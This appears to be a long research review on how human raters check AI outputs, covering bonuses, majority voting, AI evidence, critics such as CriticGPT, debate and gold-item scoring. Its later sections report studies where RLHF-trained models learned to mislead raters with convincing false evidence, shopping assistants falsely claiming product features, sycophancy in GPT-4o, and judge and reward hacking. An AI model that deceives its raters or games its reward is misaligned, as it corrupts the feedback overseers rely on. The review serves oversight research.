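The researchers also offered the bonus to raters who could see the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, but these raters still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. This conflicts with earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Jain and colleagues, in which bonuses reduced over-reliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a result closer to DeepMind's, in which wrong AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when they were paid for accuracy. That study used questions about small visual details in films, chosen because the AI would nearly always get them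 wrong.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus on a larger group, 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. They told a random half of the workers that the most accurate 10% would get £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee.

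The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, errors caught or false alarms. But it was also tiny, because the average worker had a one-in-ten chance of winning it, which made its expected value 7.5 pence, about 4% of the fee.

The kinds of error that workers missed suggest that a larger bonus might not have helped much either. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and the roughly 79% of workers who rejected it needed the rules explained.

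These two experiments and a third test of payment, by the research group Modulo Research, are limited evidence about bonuses. A company could offer far more than a few pence. It could also pay raters for each gold item they answer correctly, so that the bonus would depend less on luck or on beating other raters.

### Pooling several raters' votes

In the DeepMind study, an average of 5.3 people rated each sentence. Taking the majority verdict raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, a clearer gain than the bonus produced, but it takes about five times as much work per sentence.

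Pooling votes also helped much less than it would have if the raters' mistakes were unrelated. In that case, five raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would have reached a correct majority verdict about 90% of the time. The raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences. Voting lowers accuracy on a sentence that misleads most people. If each rater has a 40% chance of judging it correctly, the majority of five has only a 32% chance.

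Majority voting worked better here than it would for journal reviewers because each rater had to judge one particular sentence, and most of those judgments were right.

### Showing raters what an AI found

The DeepMind researchers also tried nine ways of showing raters the AI's work, with different raters for each. In the version that helped most, raters saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected as evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. The table compares this version with no help and with a version that included the reasoning and verdict. The last figure in the bottom row is calculated from the other two.

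| What raters saw | Accuracy on hard sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict followed it, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only evidence gained less when the AI was right but did no worse when it was wrong. Raters over-relied on the verdict even though the researchers had warned everyone with AI help that the information could be misleading.

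Another group saw two AI arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These raters' accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from raters with no help. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit when it was right either. Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other kind of help. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides. Accuracy changed little with search results alone (68.7%) or with six versions that used other combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence.

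The benefit of showing raters evidence is uncertain. It was the only significant gain among nine versions (p = 0.023), and it wouldn't be surprising to get one such result by chance. When raters could earn a bonus, those who saw the evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

Evidence may also have a different effect when it comes with a conclusion. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports how 46 doctors responded to AI advice that differed from their own answers. When the advice included a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice more often (77%, against 34% without a citation), but doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice much less often (35%, against 92%). The DeepMind raters had quotations without a conclusion, so they had to work out for themselves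 what the quotations implied.

### When objecting takes more work

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Some workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to find and enter the correct one. Workers who had to supply a correction accepted more of the errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics.

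The extra work therefore seems to have made workers less willing to object, but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. This is still a problem for a company that mainly wants to find its AI's errors. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether each suggestion is right and another correct those the first group flags.

Workers who were wary of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. They also wrongly rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier, and found that attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The paper shows the size of the effect only in charts. More than half of the workers hadn't taken the survey, and their results resembled those of people who liked AI. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) likewise concludes that people's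 evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

Four of the seven suggestions that counted toward the results were wrong, so skeptical workers had an advantage. If only one in ten had been wrong, they might have been less accurate than the others. The results therefore don't show that companies should hire skeptics.

A bad first impression of the AI did not make workers more careful. Those whose first three suggestions were all wrong did about as well on the rest as those whose first three were all right. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped people's later behavior. Three examples may be too few to have that effect.

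### Experts who check an AI's judgments

A company that uses AI raters may ask people to check the ratings. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with the reasons for it, rated how much they agreed and could change their own score.

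The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors. The analysis covered 26 planted errors. On average, an expert clearly disagreed with 44% of them and with 10% of the AI's correct scores, a sensitivity (d') of about 1.13. Experts caught 55% of the scores that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. They were somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

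Experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad AI score without acting on it, but an expert who has already scored a video and thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep their own score. Their reluctance to revise is a bigger problem when the AI is right and their first score was wrong.

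On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error, measured against the reference answers, fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. The gain was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points, when the researchers used reference answers based only on the experts' original scores. No group scored the videos twice without AI help, so a second look might account for some of the improvement.

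In translation, a second look seems to help by itself. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, a Google study by Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), professional translators marked every error they found in machine translations. When they returned to their own marks, they deleted about a tenth and added 30% to 41% more. When they reviewed another translator's marks, they added 55% to 59% more. Agreement between separate groups of raters also improved, which suggests that many of the new marks were real errors and not just the result of greater suspicion.

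Riley and colleagues tested raters for over-reliance by planting false marks that labeled a random word or two as a major error. Raters left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones. A few raters accounted for much of this. One kept 78.8% of the false marks, while the typical rater kept 8.8% or 13.5%, depending on the language pair. A company could plant similar marks to find raters who approve whatever they see.

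Starting from an AI's marks also gave better results than starting from nothing, and took slightly less time. The translators added about two new marks for each one the AI had made. A list of errors may cause less over-reliance than a verdict, because it leaves open whether there are more errors to find.

### Checklists and rubrics for raters

The usual equivalent of a checklist for raters is a rubric, a written guide to what to judge and how to score it. Companies and researchers routinely use rubrics, but few experiments seem to have compared raters given a rubric with raters given none.

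The translators in the Google study all used MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an itemized scheme in which raters give each error a category and a severity. Riley and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that evaluations improved when experts marked errors in this much detail. That argument combines the effects of a more detailed scheme and more expert raters, and a company would want to know how much each contributes.

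*RubricBench* (2026) reports one of the closest tests to a rubric trial. Two experienced annotators chose the better of two answers in 100 cases, and did worse with rubrics written by an AI model than with rubrics written by people. With the same change, an AI rater's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 54.0%, which is barely better than guessing. This suggests that a bad rubric can do harm, but the test can't show how much a good one helps because nobody judged the answers without a rubric.

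Other studies measured whether raters agreed. In *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (2025), people looked for places where AI-written study advice contradicted the instructions given to the AI. On a first set of 81 texts, they agreed slightly less than would be expected by chance (a kappa of −0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After discussing their disagreements and refining their rubric, they agreed perfectly on a second round. The discussion may have mattered as much as the rubric, but the study didn't test them separately.

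Raters can disagree even when they have a detailed rubric. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), raters scored AI answers from 1 to 5 after 30 minutes of training, using a detailed rubric and a reference answer. Pairs of raters gave the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by two points or more 17.1% of the time. They tended to agree about which answers were poor but disagree about which were very good.

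Even when a rubric increases agreement, raters may be agreeing on the wrong answer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this on AI raters. Clarifying the rubric brought the raters closer to one another on one of three test datasets, but no closer to human experts on any. The same could happen with people, since a rubric that tells everyone to reward the wrong thing will make their ratings more consistent.

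### Training and practice

Evidence on training raters with examples of known errors is also scarce. The closest experiments taught ordinary users how AI systems fail, and had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), people worked on a ranking problem with an AI that tended to agree with their mistakes. Lessons in AI literacy and prompt writing made the AI less likely to repeat a user's wrong ranking, but its advice still reflected users' errors.

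*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of AI in a science task. But it cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce students' over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. People can know that an AI makes mistakes and still not know which of its answers are wrong. Doctors had the same problem with the checklist about biased thinking.

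Practice may help more. In a later wave of the DeepMind study, rater accuracy rose to 82.7%, and Jain and colleagues think practice was part of the reason. But raters were not randomly assigned to practice, so the more capable ones may have been more likely to come back.

Showing the AI's evidence, which had helped less practiced raters most, did not significantly improve the accuracy of these more practiced raters. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A company that tests a form of AI help on new raters may therefore need to test it again once they have experience.

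### Should raters decide before they see the AI's view?

Seeing an AI's answer first can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

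One remedy for over-reliance is to have raters commit to a verdict before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such interventions have reduced over-reliance more consistently than explanations of the AI's reasoning, at least in one-off decisions. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent.

The order may matter less in some tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which doctors received an AI's diagnosis as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed more accurately than doctors who used conventional resources. Another option is to ask people questions designed to make them reason about the answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which such questions made people better at spotting flawed claims by an AI.

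These studies were mostly about people using AI advice to make a decision, not about raters whose judgments train a model. The experts who scored teaching videos did rate before seeing the AI's view, but so did everyone in that experiment, so it can't show whether that order helped. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) points out that a drawback of rating this way is that raters get no support. It proposes that experts decide what information a good answer must contain, in effect writing a checklist, and that an AI then check many answers against it.

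### Where AI raters already do better

On some tasks, an AI rater is already at least as good as a typical human one. The DeepMind system, which used a model much weaker than current ones, scored 87.7%, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. The AI that scored teaching videos was about as close to the experts' consensus as the median expert was. It also noticed that one biology video put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, which all 12 experts had missed. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of students' written answers, concludes that a language model could replace one of the human raters on 91 of 103 scoring criteria, based on how well the raters agreed rather than whether they were right. In the translation study, however, professional translators marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems did, though those systems used GPT-4 and Gemini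 1.0 Pro, which are now old.

People can still improve accuracy when the AI is the better rater overall. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combination was right on 89.3% of all the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

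The gain may be smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. The method also needs an AI rater that is reliably less confident when it is wrong. If it is confidently wrong about a sentence, no person will see that sentence.

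## Do AI critics and opposing arguments help raters?

Raters who see an AI's verdict tend to accept it. A company can try to prevent this by also showing them opposing arguments. These can come from a critic, a model that lists the faults it finds in an output, or from a debate, in which two models argue for opposite verdicts and the rater decides between them.

Opposing arguments have helped people mainly when the AI's first verdict was wrong. If the AI is usually right, they can lower accuracy overall. AI critics catch many bugs that human reviewers miss, but they also report bugs that don't exist. In one recent study, programmers who had an AI's review found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

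### A devil's advocate that never tires

Debaters, like a devil's advocate, argue for whatever position they are given, so only the content of their objections can help the rater. The fact that a critic objects can also be informative, if the critic flags faulty answers more often than sound ones.

A model can generate objections to thousands of answers at little cost, and its output may draw on knowledge the rater lacks. That can help the rater find errors, but a rater who can't refute a clever false argument may give up a correct verdict. When Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the debater with the true position should usually win, even when the judge knows less than either side.

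### Reading both sides first

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies by the group Modulo Research. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. For each question, participants chose between two possible answers, questioned the model GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. When the researchers asked it directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

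A random half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups would have done at least as well by copying the model, which was right 75% of the time.

On the questions that the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). The paper shows the size of this gain only in a chart, but a gain of about 16 percentage points on that quarter of the questions would account for the whole four-point gap. The researchers found no matching loss where the model was right. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so another experiment needs to confirm it.

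The arguments may have made people trust the model less in general, without helping them recognize its mistakes. After the conversation, the odds people gave the model's answer rose to about five times their earlier level among those who hadn't read the arguments, and to about three times among those who had. The experiment did not show that the arguments helped people adjust their trust according to whether the model was right.

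Participants overcame a wrong answer from the model in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's responses, used information in them to work out the answer, or did both. Errors would be harder to catch if the model gave the same false answer throughout.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

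The second study gave people more time and let them search the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

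People with the list got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Another ten people who worked without any AI help also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the other 106 people.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so someone who checks five statements and finds them correct may become more confident in the conclusion even though a sixth is wrong.

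Payment made no clear difference in either study, but neither was a good test of paying for accuracy. In the first, the researchers told half the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their way of questioning the model improved its accuracy by at least ten percentage points on 72 similar questions. People who knew about the bonus were no more accurate than those who didn't. Nobody earned it, though one person's method came close, raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

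In the second study, the last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each right answer, on top of $17.50 per question. They got about 75% right, compared with about 73% for earlier participants, and research still made them more confident in wrong answers. But the researchers had also changed the instructions, and they didn't randomly assign who was offered the bonus.

### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

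OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to help its raters by commenting on faults in code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in the code and describe each one as a reviewer would. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

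CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human contractors did, although the paper gives the catch rates only in a chart. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software involved. When the code contained ChatGPT's own bugs instead of planted ones, raters preferred the AI's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons.

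CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real faults but also raised more false alarms, so favoring longer or shorter ones worked much like changing how readily a checker flags problems. The researchers did not know which balance between missed faults and false alarms would be best for training a model.

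Pairing CriticGPT with a person seems to have done more than shift the threshold for flagging a bug. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but had fewer invented bugs. They kept or deleted its comments more often than they added new ones, so much of their contribution was to remove false alarms.

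CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases thought the problem should substantially lower the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% includes only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some raters may also have believed a false complaint. OpenAI did not test whether training on the improved reviews would produce a better model.

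### What AI reviews do to human reviewers

Later research gives less reason to expect AI reviews to help skilled people find serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code using AI-written reviews. The AI reviews changed what the developers paid attention to. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they neither saved time nor felt more confident.

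AI and human reviewers seem to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared 447 human comments on 179 code changes with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT made the same point as only 10% of the human comments. It also raised many issues that people had not, but only about 40% of these were meaningful, so a person would have to discard the rest. The study did not test how reading ChatGPT's reviews affects human reviewers.

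### Debate before a human judge

In early experiments with short debates, reading the arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reported better results with debaters who could read a text that the judge could not. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time.

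Khan and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between language models also helped, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that when a stronger model was the only adviser, judges agreed with it more often and became less accurate. Persuasive skill is therefore less likely to mislead judges when someone equally skilled argues the other side.

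In those experiments, a debate could help by revealing passages the judge had not seen. More recent studies have tested people's judgment of factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Before and after a three-round exchange with GPT-4o, participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides and cited sources. In the comparison sessions, a single copy argued for a verdict chosen at random. The last two rows of the table combine results that the paper reports separately.

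| What people heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| One adviser who was right | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser who was wrong | 61% | 37% |

In 140 sessions, people started with the right answer and heard a single adviser argue against it, and about half the time they ended with the wrong answer. Among people with mainstream views, debate turned about 13% of right answers into wrong ones, compared with 36% for a single adviser. Skeptics also improved more with debate, but that difference could be due to chance. Each person took part in many sessions, so the results are less certain than they would be from 896 independent sessions.

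*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions covered scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser who was right half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

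The gain looks large partly because the debate group started with fewer right answers than guessing would produce. A group that starts low by bad luck will tend to improve when asked again. The final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, differ by about nine points. Judging by the percentages, the groups probably had only about 92 and 80 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Debate also left people wrong about 42% of the time. Five commercial AI models scored between 85% and 93% on the same kind of question before reading any debate, so anyone who trusted those models would have done better to ask them directly. But debate is meant for supervising a model that people don't yet have good reason to trust.

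Combining several people's answers after a debate helped more than having them discuss it. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. When groups discussed the debate instead, individual accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of answers given after the debate were right, compared with 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A company could therefore keep the confident judgments and send the rest to someone else.

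Whether debate will keep working as models improve is uncertain. Carro and colleagues think it helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and cite research in which it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a large advantage for the AI could be a problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared four kinds of contest between an AI system and a weaker overseer. Debate did best, but in all four the overseer succeeded less often as the AI system grew stronger.

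### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

A third approach, called evaluative AI, gives people the evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to them. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested it with 450 people in Germany, who had to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose which provision of German law each one broke. One group worked without AI help, one saw a single suggested provision with a short explanation, and one saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with AI help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

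| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision after bad advice | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision after good advice | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time after good advice | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Accuracy fell slightly after good advice. The drop was not statistically significant, but the experiment could not rule out a meaningful loss. Arguments for and against helped most when the wrong provision was close to the right one. They did not improve the reasons people wrote for their reports.

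These results suggest that people became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more willing to reject advice. If a right answer after bad advice counts as a caught error and a wrong answer after good advice counts as a false alarm, sensitivity (d') is about 1.0 with one suggestion and 1.6 with arguments for and against. This measure is rough because someone could reject a bad suggestion and still choose another wrong provision.

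The bad advice was also less forceful in the evaluative version, which gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than the others but did not highlight it. Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two AI groups, so their analysis doesn't show whether evaluative AI was better than no help. They also excluded people who had reported harmless posts. The experiment therefore can't show whether the arguments made people suspicious of legal content, which would matter to a platform handling millions of posts.

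### What opposition costs when the AI is right

The experiments by Rahman and Sekwenz both included cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so their results can be used to estimate how accurate people would be with a better or worse AI if they responded to its advice in the same way.

| How often the AI is right | COVID-19 claims: one adviser | COVID-19 claims: debate | Illegal posts: one suggestion | Illegal posts: arguments for and against |
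|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 66% | 78% |
| 75% | 72% | 70% | 77% | 80% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 83% | 81% |

On these figures, debate is better than a single adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time, and arguments for and against are better than one suggestion only if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. This helps explain why debate did well against advisers who were right half the time, while the Modulo Research study found no clear overall gain with a model that was right 75% of the time. The thresholds are uncertain because people would probably trust an AI more if they knew it was usually right.

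Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure for a company that employs raters to find its AI's mistakes. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers. At the rates in the experiment on illegal posts, raters shown one suggestion would correct 46 of those mistakes and wrongly change about 120 right answers. Raters shown both sides would correct 74 and wrongly change about 162. They would correct 28 more mistakes but introduce about 42 more, which might be acceptable if someone else checked every change.

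Sekwenz and colleagues suggest using evaluative AI selectively, for instance when the AI's confidence is low. That would spare raters much of the extra work on answers that are probably right. But Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment used sentences on which the AI's confidence was low, and raters who saw two opposing AI arguments did no better than raters with no help.

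## How does rating AI outputs differ from reviewing, auditing and bug hunting?

Results from journal reviewing, auditing and bug hunting may not carry over to rating AI outputs, because rating differs from that work in five ways. Training a model on ratings tends to preserve the errors that raters miss. Many rating tasks have no known right answer. Raters usually spend minutes on a judgment, not hours. Their verdicts enter training without an author or editor deciding whether to act on them. Different raters often make the same mistakes.

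These differences make fixed checklists and payment per error less promising for raters than for other checkers. They also make a mistake that most raters share far more harmful than one that only a single rater makes. But companies can test and retrain raters much more cheaply than journals can test reviewers.

### Training favors the errors that raters miss

A scientist's honest mistakes don't depend much on what reviewers overlook. A model's mistakes may, because training rewards whatever raters approve.

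In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 45 raters judge the outputs of small models. In one task, raters saw a model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that choice. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it. Raters earned more money for correct judgments in both tasks.

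Raters approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained with reinforcement learning, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be right. The table shows how often raters withheld approval from wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built for the task and the other with a reward model built from general user preferences.

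| Task | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, general reward | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | 70% | 52% |

Raters had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the evidence the trained models made up was more convincing, and their answers contained fewer contradictions. Their faulty programs often passed the tests that raters wrote and had fewer of the common mistakes that raters looked for first.

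Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. The model in training was given only its beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

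Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they removed the full passages but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy still didn't fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore wasn't the only cause of the original result. They reran one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with human raters.

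Wen's team replied that limited information is realistic, because people often don't have time to read a long source. The critique doesn't change the finding that people caught fewer errors in these particular models' outputs, but it weakens the claim that standard training produces such models. It also suggests that the danger is greatest when whoever gives the reward can't see the facts.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of that kind, in shopping assistants whose users could see a product's price but not its features. When one small model's own information showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature a user wanted, the model still claimed that the product had it in 12% of cases before training for user satisfaction and in 68% after. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar case in a commercial product,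 an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made it endorse users' grandiose claims about themselves. Chandna and colleagues point out that such cases came from training on users' feedback, which differs from the judgments of paid raters.

The problem also arises when an AI does the rating. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), one AI judge's acceptance of answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91% during training, with no detectable gain in accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed AI judge became steadily worse at telling right from wrong mathematical answers as a stronger model trained against it. When the researchers added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without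 the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the known answers instead.

One advantage of adversarial roles is that a critic trained alongside the model can learn to find its new errors. A checklist stays the same until someone rewrites it, so it may list errors that training has already removed. But a critic can also learn to mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was wrong.

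### Scoring raters when nobody knows the answer

A bug bounty works because a hunter can demonstrate a fault. A rater who prefers one explanation of a poem to another can't prove the preference correct, so a company can't simply pay for each right rating. Its main alternatives are to mix in gold items, whose correct ratings are already known, or to compare raters with one another.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold items should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. A rater who does well enough on them gets a bonus on top of basic pay. Suppose a company hides 20 gold items, each with two possible answers, and pays the bonus for at least 17 correct. A careful rater who gets 95% right will earn it about 98% of the time. A rater who guesses on half the items, and so gets about 72.5% right,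 will earn it about 16% of the time. Luck matters much less with 20 items than it did in the DeepMind bonus experiment, where five right out of six could be enough for the bonus.

In an experiment on Prolific, Liu and colleagues found that their gold items revealed raters' behavior better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular response. A company can also make gold items for matters of taste. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and checking how often they prefer the better model's answer. The weaker model will sometimes write the better answer, so a rater can be judged only over many pairs.

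Gold items mostly test attention. If only items with near-certain answers qualify, the set will leave out the errors that nearly everybody misses, which are the ones training favors. For instance, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions from examples on which people had already shown very high agreement.

Raters can also learn to recognize gold items. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that let workers pool information about their tasks. Because a company has a limited number of gold items, the system could identify them, even when the company varied them at random. A worker could then be careful on those tasks and guess on the rest. In the study, however, workers who used the plug-in spent more time on the gold items without neglecting the others, and their work improved overall.

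Peer prediction scores a rater by how well their answers predict those of other raters, so it doesn't need any known answers. Paying for agreement alone would be a mistake, because everyone could agree by always answering "accurate". *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a version in which a rater gains a point for giving the same answer as another rater on the same item, and loses a point if their answer matches the other rater's answer on a different item.

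Suppose two people rate sentences, half of which are accurate. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they give the same sentence the same rating 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Their ratings of two different sentences match 50% of the time, so they average 0.18 points (0.68 − 0.50).

| What both raters do | Match on same item | Match on different items | Average score | Score after allowing for the AI's answers |
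|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Always answer "accurate" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the same AI | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

Raters who copy the same AI earn nearly three times as much as those who work honestly. The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, in an example where the AI is also right 80% of the time. The company gets its own answers from the AI and compares raters only across items the AI answered the same way. Two raters who copy the AI then match on different items as often as on the same one, so their score falls to zero. Careful raters still score above zero because they agree about things the AI's answers don't show.

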